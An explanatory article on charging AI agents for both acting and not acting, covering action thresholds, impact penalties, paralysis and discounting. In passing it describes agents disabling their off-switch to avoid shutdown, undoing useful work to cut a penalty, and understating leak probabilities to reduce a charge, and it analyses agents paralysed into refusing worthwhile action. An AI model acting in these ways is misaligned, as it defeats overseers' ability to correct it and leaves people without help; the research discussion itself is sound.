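# Charging an AI agent for both intervention and inaction, and the trade-off between fast response and thorough deliberation

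## What does it mean to charge an agent for both acting and not acting?

Charging an agent for both intervention and inaction means giving it a decision rule that assigns a cost to each. An agent here is any system that chooses among actions, such as a robot, a program that watches a network for intruders, or an assistant built on a language model. In many such systems, the designer assigns a numerical cost to each thing that can go wrong. The agent estimates how likely each one is and chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities.

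Designers have good reasons to charge an agent for acting. A robot that moves can break things, an assistant that speaks up interrupts someone, and a monitor that halts a process may halt the wrong one. This charge is called the intervention cost. The agent also has a null action, the option its designer counts as doing nothing. If the null action carries no charge, a high enough intervention cost can lead the agent to do nothing forever. Designers can address this by charging for inaction as well. But an agent that is still thinking is also not acting, so a charge on inaction can penalize thinking and push the agent to decide sooner, with less reflection.

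The designer decides what counts as the null action, and the choice is not always easy. Silence is the natural choice for a chat assistant, but if a program steering a car lets go of the wheel, that can't be treated as doing nothing. Mathematically, the null action is just another option with its own consequences. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unasked, lists silence as an option alongside asking, assisting and acting, and measures an intervention's value as its gain over silence.

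### The action threshold

Suppose an agent at a pumping station can close a valve but cannot be sure whether there is a leak. Closing the valve when there is no leak interrupts the water supply needlessly and carries a charge of 10. Leaving it open when there is a leak carries a charge of 90. The units could be thousands of dollars, but only the proportions matter here. The two correct choices carry no charge.

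| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 0 | 10 |
| Leave it open | 90 | 0 |

Write A for the cost of a needless action, M for the cost of a missed need, and p for the probability, in the agent's estimate, that there is a need. Acting costs A only when there was no need, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Not acting costs M only when there was one, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)A ≤ pM, which rearranges to

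p ≥ A / (A + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For the valve it is 10/(10 + 90), or 0.10, so the agent should close the valve once it estimates a one-in-ten chance of a leak. Nine out of ten closures made exactly at this threshold will be needless, but the threshold is still correct because nine needless closures incur a total charge of 90, the same as one missed leak. This assumes the agent is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it states match the frequencies observed later. If leaks occur only once in a hundred times when the agent puts their chance at one in ten, it will close the valve far too often, and the threshold calculation will not show why.

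Suppose the designer also charges 5 for every closure, needless or not, perhaps because the valve wears a little each time. The expected charge is now 10(1 − p) + 5 for closing the valve and still 90p for leaving it open, and the two are equal at p = 0.15. The agent is therefore more reluctant to close the valve, as the designer intended. Language models can also become more reluctant to act when they are told of a charge for acting. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus 4.8 model monitoring another agent intervened in all 60 decisions when there was no stated charge for intervening, and less and less often as the charge rose.

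If the designer keeps the charge of 5 but removes the charge of 90, the agent is charged for closing the valve but not for letting a leak continue. Leaving the valve open now carries a charge of zero at every p, while closing it carries a charge of at least 5, even when the agent is certain of a leak. So the agent never closes the valve. The formula gives a threshold of 15/10, or 1.5, and a probability can't exceed 1. This is the simplest form of paralysis, in which an agent keeps doing nothing even though a better action is available.

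### Why only differences matter

An agent's choice depends on the differences between the charges for its options, and any amount they all share cancels out. Making sure that every option carries some charge is therefore not enough to fix the problem. If we put the 90 back, then add 5 to the charge for leaving the valve open and 5 to the charge for closing it, the threshold returns to 0.10, where it was before the additions.

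*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) has a small example of this. Its controller can have a language model answer, compute again, fetch supporting text first, or abstain, and every one of these has a price: 1.0 for answering, 2.0 for resampling, 3.0 for retrieving and resampling, 0.5 for abstaining. That looks like a charge on inaction. But subtract 0.5 from all four prices and the ranking of the options stays the same, with abstaining now free and answering at 0.5. The price list as a whole favours abstention. (Not by much: with the weight of 0.02 that the paper puts on costs, the gap between answering and abstaining is worth 0.01 on its measure of quality.)

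A well-specified agent doesn't need a separate charge on inaction. A utility function scores every outcome the agent could bring about or fail to prevent, so a complete one already includes the harm of omission. Suppose a leak does damage of 1,000 with the valve open and 910 with the valve closed, because most of the harm comes before any closure can help. Leaving the valve open during a leak then adds a loss of 90, which the agent takes into account without a separate charge. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to turn any table of rewards into a table of losses: for each state of the world, subtract each action's payoff from the best payoff available in that state. The paper then presents the same decisions in eight wordings, including insurance policies, bets, and choices between sure and uncertain payments,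 and the threshold for acting is the same in all of them.

A designer who adds an inaction charge to an objective that already includes the harm from inaction counts that harm twice. In the valve example, adding a second 90 raises M to 180 and lowers the threshold to 10/190, about 0.053. The agent then closes the valve at roughly half the probability that would justify closing it.

An explicit charge for inaction matters when the objective omits the harm of not acting. That harm is easy to overlook because a closure is logged with a time and a cost code, while a leak that the agent could have stopped may appear only on somebody else's repair bill. Leaving a cost out is also different from judging it to be zero. In one case from Yamin and colleagues, a student is at risk of dropping out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a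 dropout probability of 100/1,100, or 0.091. If either figure is withheld, the threshold can't be calculated, and the correct response is to report the probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. Six small language models, asked for a direct answer before any special training, correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11 to 43 percent of items. A controller that runs on plain arithmetic does no better, because it treats a blank entry as zero.

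Some limits on an agent should not be weighed against the charges for acting and not acting. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard limit on which actions are open to the agent, and keep it in a record that only verified consent can change. On their account, an agent without permission may not act, however high the expected benefit of acting or the charge for not acting.

### Three kinds of cost of inaction

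"Cost of inaction" loosely covers three different charges that the rule applies when the agent does not act.

Omission cost is the expected harm of not acting when there was a need to act. It depends on the state of the world: 90 if there is a leak and zero if the pipe is sound. This is the M in the formula, weighted by the probability of a leak. Ideally, a designer would charge this amount, but the designer can't always calculate it because that requires some knowledge of what would have happened had the agent acted.

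Delay cost is the loss per unit of time while a decision is pending, and it links a charge for inaction to the length of deliberation. If a leak does 3 units of damage a minute and the agent spends four minutes comparing pressure readings, it has lost 12 units whatever it decides. If the pipe is sound, the same four minutes may use up nothing but electricity.

A flat inaction charge is a fixed amount for every time step without action, whatever the state of the world. It is the easiest inaction charge to implement, since it requires only a clock, and also the crudest. At 1 a minute, an agent watching a sound pipe is charged 10 over ten minutes, as much as it would be charged for a needless closure.

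An observer at the pumping station can't tell an agent that has decided to leave the valve open from one that hasn't decided yet, because the valve is open in both cases. An agent that puts the chance of a leak at 0.04 and leaves the valve open has chosen well, since the expected cost is 3.6, against 9.6 for closing it. That choice is a considered abstention, a completed decision not to act. Delay cost applies only to an agent that is still working through the readings and has a decision pending. A flat charge for inaction falls on both agents, so it penalises a good decision as well as indecision. In practice the two can be hard to separate. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent that stays silent can keep observing, and it may reopen a settled decision when the next reading arrives.

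A designer can distinguish abstaining from continuing to look by giving abstention its own charge. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) does this for agents that act on information they stored earlier. The agent acts only if the expected loss is no greater than a stated charge for abstaining and the action also passes two separate limits on risk. Otherwise it abstains and incurs that charge once. The paper's ideal version of the rule, which it uses as a yardstick, adds the option of running another check first, with a separate charge, so the rule compares abstaining and checking further as different options.

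### Where the idea comes from

No single paper seems to have founded this way of thinking, but part of it appears in early work on machines that read print. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated the recognition of smudged or noisy characters as a problem of minimising expected risk, and allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. Highleyman (1962) set out a simple version of the penalties, with zero for a correct reading, c for a wrong one, and a smaller but still positive amount for a rejection. Under these penalties, the machine should reject a character when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the rejection penalty divided by c. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for passing the character to a clerk, the machine should hand over any character on which its chance of a mistake is above 0.2. If the rejection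 penalty were zero, the machine would hand over every character about which it had the slightest doubt, which is the same problem as with the silent valve.

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) went on to relate the error rate to the rejection rate under the optimum rule. Later work on classifiers that can abstain usually starts from that paper. For example, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits it with the cost-based model, although the 1957 paper already includes both the expected risk and the rejections.

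In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* extended the approach from reading characters to helping people. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment. The paper assigns one utility to acting and another to not acting, both for when the user wants the action and for when the user doesn't. It then plots the expected utility of acting and of not acting as two straight lines against the probability that the user wants the action. The lines cross at the action threshold, which is the same as A/(A + M) where A and M are differences in utility.

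Horvitz's utilities change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a real need does more harm. The penalty for not acting therefore already varies with the situation. Horvitz also saw that help loses value if it comes late and distracts if it comes early, and had LookOut wait before offering help for a time that depended on the length of the message.

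Letting the agent ask for help adds a third line to the plot and a second threshold. Suppose the valve agent can phone an operator who always knows whether there is a leak, and is charged 3 for the call. Leaving the valve open has the lowest expected charge when the chance of a leak is below about 0.03, and closing it has the lowest above 0.70. Between those thresholds, the agent should call. If the operator takes nine minutes to reply and a leak does damage of 3 a minute, calling adds a further charge of 27 when there is a leak. The agent should then call only when the chance of a leak is between roughly 0.05 and 0.19, and close the valve without calling when it is higher.

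LookOut also let users set the thresholds by hand instead of specifying utilities. Horvitz noted that a threshold chosen this way still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who tells an assistant to speak up only when it is 90 percent sure is in effect treating a needless interruption as nine times as bad as a missed chance to help, even if they would disagree when asked. Deriving thresholds from the penalties for errors is still in use. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets a proactive assistant's threshold from the penalties for false alarms and missed help, and cites Chow.

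General proposals for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) that explicitly charge for both acting and not acting are harder to find. The nearest example, *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), is narrower. It describes a robot that keeps planning without moving, because a small penalty for committing to a move makes waiting one more moment look slightly better each time it plans. One remedy is an "anti-idle tax", which grows while the robot stands still and resets when it moves. With both the penalty and the tax, the robot is charged for acting and for not acting. But the paper treats the penalty as a cause of the problem, not as a safety measure, and the tax is one of several patches for a single symptom in a paper that argues such local fixes are not enough. The tax is also similar to the flat inaction charge, because it depends on how long the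 robot has stood still and not on whether the wait leaves anyone worse off. A predicted breach of the safety margin can override the push to move.

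## Why can an agent that pays only for acting end up doing nothing?

The valve agent stopped acting because its designer penalized it for closing the valve but not for the damage from a leak. Designers rarely make that mistake so plainly. More often, an agent is rewarded for completing a task and still does nothing. A penalty for side effects may outweigh the reward, the agent may keep putting off a move it has already planned, or it may be allowed to act only when several checks all pass, which never happens.

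### Penalties for side effects

A reward function, the formula that scores what an agent does, usually covers the task and little else. A factory robot whose reward depends only on finished widgets has no reason to avoid smashing a machine in its way. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty for such damage that doesn't require a list of things to avoid. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent auxiliary goals besides its real one and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Breaking equipment makes many goals harder to reach, so the method penalizes it even if none of the auxiliary goals is about equipment.

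Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less than earlier ones. Write ∅ for the null action. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and at each step the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

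Here R is the reward for the real task, Scale(s) is the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅), and λ is a weight that the designer sets. When a is ∅, every term in the penalty is a number minus itself, so the null action has a penalty of zero in every situation, whatever the auxiliary goals are. Raising λ increases the penalty for every action with a side effect but leaves the null action's penalty at zero.

In most of the paper's experiments, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square on a small grid, which ends the episode. After that it can collect nothing for any auxiliary goal, so every Q_i(s, a) drops to zero and the penalty equals Scale(s). Reaching the goal is then worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67 but −0.2 at a weight of 1.2. Standing still is worth 0, so at the higher weight the agent gets a higher score by standing still until time runs out. Turner and colleagues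 report that their agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

The same thing can happen outside these grids. Suppose an action earns g more than the null action and has a scaled penalty of d. An agent that looks one step ahead will prefer the null action once the penalty weight λ exceeds g/d, so a large enough weight will rule out the action however useful it is.

Turner had met this problem earlier. In a 2018 LessWrong post, written as TurnTrout, he described a version in which rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never chooses an action with a scaled penalty above 1. Turner partly intended this. In one of his examples, an agent estimates a 95 percent chance that a person will try to switch it off, but it leaves the switch alone because disabling it would carry a penalty of 1.9. One commenter doubted that such an agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a constant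 penalty of 1.01 on every action, which would stop the agent from ever acting, would satisfy all but one of the properties Turner wanted from a measure of impact.

In both the post and the later paper, Turner proposed starting with a heavy penalty and relaxing it until the agent does something useful. This treats paralysis as a safe starting point, which is reasonable only if nothing bad happens while the agent is inactive. Turner also concedes in the post that greedy people could abuse the scheme, presumably by relaxing the penalty further than is safe.

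### What the agent's actions are compared with

An impact penalty compares the results of an agent's actions with a baseline. The state in which the agent started is an obvious choice. If the penalty covers every difference from that state, a robot can incur it even by standing still, because things like the hands of a clock move by themselves. The robot then has a reason to stop the clock.

A designer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent is then not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, but it is penalized for the lasting effects of useful work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it to disposal. The vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore does best by rescuing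 the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues chose a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is the one used in the formula above. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The clock moves either way, and the rescued vase is already part of the current situation, so neither adds to the penalty.

They tested all three in five small grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave its off-switch working, keep a rescued vase off the belt, and let a pallet reach a person without interfering. The agents with penalties had random auxiliary goals and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

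| Baseline | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet, and the one with inaction from the start put the vase back on the belt. Both interfered because they were penalized for standing still. Stepwise inaction removes that incentive by never penalizing the null action, but this also means that a heavy penalty on other actions can stop the agent at any point, including halfway through a job. The 2018 post records an early prediction that such agents would not commit to plans in which a lapse in action would have a large effect. In one of the post's grids, the agent did wait until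 near the end of its plan to cross a dog's path.

In the off-switch grid, the best behaviour is to let the shutdown happen and miss the goal, so an agent that does nothing there isn't paralysed. A simpler agent, which learned by trial and error and compared actions only one step ahead, failed this test. It calculated only a small penalty for disabling the switch because, if it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch on the next step. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it never reached a goal in the other grids either.

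These results date from 2019 and come from tiny worlds with five possible moves and at most 20 time steps. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates them and emphasises that even random auxiliary goals produced careful behaviour. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that when the weight of a similar penalty is above some level, the agent always picks its baseline action, and they adjust that weight while the agent runs.

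### Putting off a move

A robot can also end up standing still when the penalty for acting is small. Howard describes a robot that keeps planning because waiting always seems to carry a slightly lower penalty than moving. It has two routes to its goal, A and B, with nearly equal total penalties. The robot makes a new plan at every clock tick, and changing speed adds a small penalty.

As a made-up example, suppose each route carries a penalty of 10 and setting off from rest adds 0.1. The robot calculates a penalty of 10.1 for moving now. If it counts only the 10 for the route it will take later, waiting looks better by 0.1. Each wait loses very little, but the same comparison recurs at every tick, so the robot never moves. Its mistake is leaving out the 0.1 that setting off later would also incur. Waiting should carry a penalty of 10.1 plus whatever is lost through the delay. Waiting is then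 never better, and any loss from delay makes moving now the better choice.

Standing still isn't always a fault, so Howard's detector looks for several signs together over a recent period. The robot must have planned many times without moving, with almost no expected progress towards its goal. The cost of idling must have stayed below the cost of the best move, or only slightly above it. The robot must also have observed nothing new, because a robot that is still learning from its sensors may have a good reason to wait.

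When the detector fires, Howard would have the robot take the best safe step after a set number of ticks, then keep to that route for several steps before reconsidering. He would also let it idle only if every move has a higher penalty than idling by some margin. With a margin of 0.5, the robot in the example moves, because 10.1 is within 0.5 of 10. These rules work alongside the anti-idle tax, which ends the postponement if it is large enough, though some ties are too close for any deadline to resolve reliably. To break a tie between A and B, the robot can compare the routes two or three steps ahead.

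A robot that has set off along A might turn back at the next tick because B now looks slightly better. Howard's remedy is a margin to switch, under which a new plan replaces the current one only if it is better by a set amount. The robot can still abandon its commitment if the next step looks unsafe, if it finds a much better plan, or if it sees something that changes its understanding of the situation.

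In a related case, which Howard calls exploration paralysis, the robot keeps moving around the area it has mapped but never enters the unmapped area where its goal lies, because its penalty for uncertainty is too high. Howard lists the anti-idle tax among the remedies for this too, but the tax resets whenever the robot moves, so it would barely affect a robot that shuffles back and forth. His other suggestion, a bonus for the information gained by entering unmapped ground, addresses the problem more directly.

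Howard did not test these remedies on a paralysed robot. He simulated only a different fault, which he calls phobic avoidance. On a ten-by-ten grid, an agent remembered where food had been poisoned or missing and avoided those squares afterwards. In one run it took 12 moves when a 10-move path was available. He illustrates paralysis with a diagram and a description. He names measurements that would show whether the remedies work, such as the time until the robot's first step, but reports no values. The mechanism is easy to reproduce on paper, but Howard gives no evidence of how often it stops real robots.

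### Vetoes

Howard gives another cause of paralysis, which doesn't depend on waiting appearing to carry a lower penalty. A robot may have a safety watchdog that forbids slightly risky squares, a mission timer that penalises detours and an energy manager that discourages accelerating from rest. Each is reasonable, but if each can veto a move, together they may rule out the short route, the long route and setting off at all.

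The valve agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it has two objectives, to prevent flooding and to keep the water supply running, and may act only if the action scores at least as well as doing nothing on both. Closing the valve always interrupts the supply, so the agent can never close it, even when it is certain of a leak. If closing the valve lowers the supply score by 10 and raises the flood-prevention score by 90, adding the two gives a gain of 80, but this veto rule forbids any action that lowers the supply score, regardless of the gain in flood prevention.

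Vetoes can also stop good actions by mistake. Suppose each action must pass ten checks, and each check wrongly blocks a good action one time in ten. If the mistakes are independent, a good action passes all ten about 35 percent of the time. With thirty checks, that falls to about 4 percent.

Charging for inaction doesn't help in these cases. A veto rules out an action however heavily the other options are penalized, so the agent incurs the charge and still can't act. The designer has to change the veto itself, for example by applying it only above a certain level of harm. Howard does this for robots whose short-range and long-range planners conflict, letting the long-range planner block a step only if its predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The designer could also apply the same test to the null action. In the valve example, the flooding objective can't block leaving the valve open, because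 that is the baseline for judging every other option. If either objective could block either option, a leak would leave the agent with no permitted option, and the designer would have to decide which objective takes priority.

Attainable utility preservation also involves many goals, but it adds up the changes in how easily the agent can reach them, so a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the total. However, it penalizes making an auxiliary goal easier to reach as much as making it harder. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, which would make it better able to pursue almost any goal. One commenter on the 2018 post worried that the choice could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires.

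### The Paralysis Argument

Philosophers have found a similar problem in ordinary moral beliefs. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that common views about harm imply that people should do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd and that anyone who holds those views has to explain how to avoid it.

Their target is non-consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which whether an act is right doesn't depend only on its outcome. Most such theories treat doing harm as worse than allowing it. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism*, a reply to the argument, gives a standard illustration: it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but permissible to leave one person to drown in order to save three. Most non-consequentialists also think the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons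 for giving someone else an equal benefit.

The argument combines these views with the claim that even everyday actions have large long-term effects. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore who is born. Everything that person goes on to do is partly a result of the drive. Over the generations, some of the people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal accidents, but the drive will also prevent some accidents that would otherwise have happened. The driver can expect to cause a great deal of both harm and benefit, but has no reason to expect more of one than the other.

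MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever rolls them gets a dollar, and the roll will either save a life or kill someone. On standard non-consequentialist views, rolling is wrong because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that a harm someone allows counts as 1 and a harm they do counts as 6, since most people think it wrong to kill one person even to save five. A benefit counts as 1 whether the person causes it or allows it. If each unforeseeable effect is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit, it scores an average of (1 − 6)/2, or −2.5, if the person drives and (1 − 1)/2, or zero, if they stay at home. With a thousand such effects, the drive scores −2,500, which the benefit of getting groceries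 can't offset.

The result depends on the weight given to benefits. If benefits that someone brings about also had a weight of 6, driving would score zero as well. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that weight with an example in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Letting the other person save the five is clearly right, but a weight of 6 on benefits you bring about yourself would make saving the one score higher.

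Staying at home is the null action here, but the harms a person allows by doing so still count against them. Those harms count for less than the harms a person causes, and this difference is enough to produce paralysis. An artificial agent could be paralyzed in the same way if its side effects are as likely to be good as bad and it is penalized much more for harm it causes than for harm it allows. A penalty for inaction may then not be enough to make it act.

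One reply is to deny that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and to give harms and benefits equal weight. Driving and staying at home then both score zero on their unforeseeable effects, so the choice depends only on the groceries. But this gives up the usual explanation of why it is wrong to take someone's organs. It may not give much guidance either. As MacAskill and Mogensen note, Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, have no idea of the value of their acts because of unforeseeable effects.

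Other replies keep the distinction but deny that it leads to paralysis. One is that effects nobody could foresee have no moral importance. Another is that a driver doesn't count as doing harm when the harm comes about through other people's free choices. A third is that the drive makes nobody's prospects worse beforehand, so nobody has grounds for complaint. The argument may also rest on a mistake about what it means to allow something. Somebody who stays at home changes the traffic too, and it isn't obvious why that should count as merely letting things happen. MacAskill and Mogensen consider six objections, including versions of these, and find none of them very plausible.

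They prefer to keep the constraints on doing harm and look for actions with enough expected benefit to outweigh them. Their candidates are actions aimed at improving the very long-term future. Accepting this would free people from paralysis but commit them to a highly demanding morality, which many non-consequentialists also want to avoid.

### When it is enough to charge for acting

An agent with no separate charge on inaction can still act. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, developed a method called LICRA for training agents in settings where every action has a cost, such as fuel, transaction fees or wear on machinery. The null action carries no such cost. In each situation, the agent compares two totals and chooses the larger:

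acting: R(s, a) − c(s, a) + γ × (expected value of what follows)

not acting: R(s, 0) + γ × (expected value of what follows)

Here c is the cost of the action, 0 is the null action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The null action does not incur the cost c, but it still earns R(s, 0) and leads to whatever follows from doing nothing. If things get worse while the agent does nothing, the second total falls.

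Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 3 for each minute a leak continues and a penalty of 5 for closing the valve that stops it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent never closes the valve, its penalties are 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which add up to 30. If it waits a minute before closing the valve, the total is 3 + 0.9 × 5, or 7.5. If it closes the valve immediately, the total is 5, so the agent does that. If the leak's penalty is only 0.3 a minute, the total for never closing the valve is 3, and the agent is right to leave it open.

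LICRA learns one policy that proposes an action and another that decides whether to carry it out. Mguni and colleagues did this mainly for efficiency, because an ordinary learning agent may have to search all its actions at every step to find that doing nothing is best. They report better results than standard methods on a highway driving simulator, an investment problem and Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. A craft that never fires its engines will crash, and the game's score already penalizes crashing.

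Attainable utility preservation has the same basic form, a reward minus a charge that doesn't apply to the null action. In most of the 2019 grids, the agent lost only the reward of 1 at the goal by standing still, so any λ above 1 was enough to stop it. The valve agent loses 30 by never acting, so a charge of 5 for closing the valve doesn't stop it, but a charge of 31 would.

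## How large must the charge on inaction be?

A flat inaction charge has to be large enough to make a stalled agent act, but small enough that the agent doesn't do something harmful just to stop the charge. We call the charge per time step k and ignore discounting for now.

The charge must at least be large enough to stop an agent from repeatedly postponing a worthwhile move because waiting looks slightly better each time it plans. If waiting one more step appears to gain e and incurs a charge of k, the agent moves only when k is greater than e.

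The upper limit comes from periods when there is nothing useful to do. Suppose the agent ought to stay idle for T steps, and a single action would end the charge for good. Idling throughout costs kT. Let b be the net loss from the least harmful action available, leaving the charge aside. Once kT exceeds b, the agent scores better by taking that action than by idling. A workable charge therefore has to satisfy

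e < k < b/T.

In this example, e = 0.2 and b = 10. If the agent has to watch a sound pipe for 20 steps, b/T is 0.5, so any charge between 0.2 and 0.5 works. If it has to watch for 100 steps, b/T is 0.1, which is below the lower limit of 0.2, so no charge works. The limits meet at T = b/e, or 50 steps.

With a charge of 0.3 per step, for example, idling through the 100-step watch loses the agent 30, so it prefers to close the valve and lose 10. It does this at the first step, when it has the fewest readings to go on, because waiting only adds to the loss.

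Both limits depend on details the designer can change. The apparent gain e often comes from a planning mistake. Once Howard's stalled robot counts the penalty for setting off later, waiting no longer appears to bring a gain, so any charge above zero is enough. Howard also describes a planner that keeps replacing a workable route with one whose penalty is less than 1 percent lower. If the original route has a penalty of 10, e is less than 0.1. His margin for switching plans addresses that gain without a charge on idling.

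The upper limit on the charge depends on what counts as an action. If a robot can end the charge by twitching a wheel at a loss of 0.01, then b is 0.01 instead of 10, and any charge large enough to overcome an e of 0.2 will make the robot twitch.

A charge that grows over time, like Howard's anti-idle tax, eventually exceeds e no matter how small it starts. But it doesn't solve the problem of the long watch. Suppose the tax is c for the first idle step, 2c for the second, and so on, for a total of cT(T + 1)/2 over T steps. For the 20-step watch, c has to stay below 10/210, or about 0.048, and at just under that rate a stalled agent moves on the fifth step. For the 100-step watch, c has to stay below 10/5,050, or about 0.002. The tax then takes more than 100 steps to reach 0.2, so an agent with a real leak to stop would stand idle for the whole period.

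### A charge that depends on the need to act

The flat charge fails on the long watch because it penalizes the agent as much for watching an intact pipe as for watching a leaking one. A designer can instead make the charge proportional to the probability that action is needed. If a leak does 3 units of damage a minute and p is the probability of a leak, the charge is 3p a minute, which is the omission cost spread over time.

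This example keeps the apparent gain of 0.2 and the loss of 10 for a needless closure, and the watch lasts 100 minutes. If p stays at 0.01, the charge is 0.03 a minute and totals only 3, so the agent leaves the valve open. If p is 0.5, the charge is 1.5 a minute, far more than 0.2, so the agent closes the valve at once.

The agent stays idle for the whole watch if p is below about 0.03, and acts promptly if p is above about 0.07. Between those values it stalls, because waiting one more minute always looks better than closing the valve now, even though closing it would be better than leaving it open for 100 minutes. This stalling range disappears if the designer can get e below about 0.1.

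Mguni and colleagues tested a charge on inaction that varies with the situation. They simulated a car on a single-lane road with a reward at the end. The car slowed down unless it accelerated, and every use of the accelerator or brake carried a fixed cost plus an amount that grew with the force. Three zones of the road had penalties for driving below a minimum speed, and the penalty was larger in each successive zone. As the researchers raised the fixed cost, the car prioritised keeping up its speed in the zone with the largest penalty. A flat charge for going slowly would have given it no reason to favour that zone. But the penalties depended on the car's position, so the experiment didn't test an agent that has to estimate whether action is needed.

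The valve agent has to estimate the chance of a leak, and the charge is only as accurate as that estimate. If the agent puts the chance at 0.10 when the true figure is 0.01, the charge comes to 30 over the watch instead of 3, and the agent closes the valve on a sound pipe. If it puts the chance at 0.05 when half of such cases are leaks, the charge is 0.15 a minute, less than the apparent gain from waiting, and the agent keeps waiting while the pipe leaks. Unlike a flat charge, this one requires the agent's probabilities to be calibrated, at least in the range where the decision changes, and not just to rank dangerous situations above safe ones.

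Using the charge to train the agent creates another difficulty, because an agent charged according to its own stated probability of a leak can reduce the charge by stating a lower one. The designer can avoid this by charging 3 for every minute that a leak actually ran and nothing when the pipe was sound. Over many similar cases this averages 3p, where p is the true frequency of leaks, and the agent can't reduce it by misreporting. But somebody has to find out afterwards whether there was a leak. That is easy with a burst pipe, but it is much harder to tell whether an assistant stayed silent when its user could have used help.

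### Discounting as a charge for delay

Many agents discount later rewards, which gives them a reason to hurry even without an explicit charge on inaction. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action with a net benefit of 10 is worth 10 now and 9.9 one step later. The delay loses 0.1, which is less than the apparent gain of 0.2 from waiting, so the agent still puts off the action.

For a net benefit B and a discount factor γ, one step of delay loses (1 − γ)B. In this example, discounting makes the agent act only if the benefit is above 20 or the factor is below 0.98. Lowering the factor to 0.97 would raise the loss per step of delay to 0.3, but it would also make the agent neglect the long-term results of its actions, because the factor applies to all its rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its value at a factor of 0.99 and only 5 percent at 0.97.

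It is better to choose the factor based on what it stands for. Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, suggests reading a factor of 0.9 as a 10 percent chance of not reaching the next step. On that reading, 0.99 means the opportunity has a 1 percent chance of disappearing at each step, and the 0.1 is the expected loss from waiting. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, equates the factor with an interest rate of (1/γ) − 1, which here is about 1 percent a step.

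Unlike a flat charge, discounting doesn't push an agent into harmful actions. A net loss of 10 shrinks to 9.9 if the agent puts it off by a step, so an agent watching a sound pipe has even less reason to close the valve. But the agent also gains by putting off costs it can't avoid, such as an expensive repair.

A designer can combine discounting with a flat charge k. The total charge for idling forever is then finite. It equals k/(1 − γ), or 100k when γ is 0.99. To keep the agent from closing the valve at a loss of 10, k must be below 0.1. But the agent needs an incentive of more than 0.2 to start a job worth 10, and discounting provides only 0.1 of that, so k must also be above 0.1. No charge meets both conditions, though a slightly smaller e would allow one.

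### Charging every step alike

Suppose the designer charges c for every step, whether the agent acts or not. If the task lasts N steps whatever the agent does, every plan has the same total charge, cN, which cancels out when the plans are compared.

The charge no longer cancels if the agent can end the task. A plan that finishes after n steps is charged cn, so each step saved raises its return by c. Designers often want this. In an example from the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming*, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid and gets a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches an end state. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it was and still gets −1. The agent can't avoid the charge by staying at the edge, so it does best to take the shortest path to an end state.

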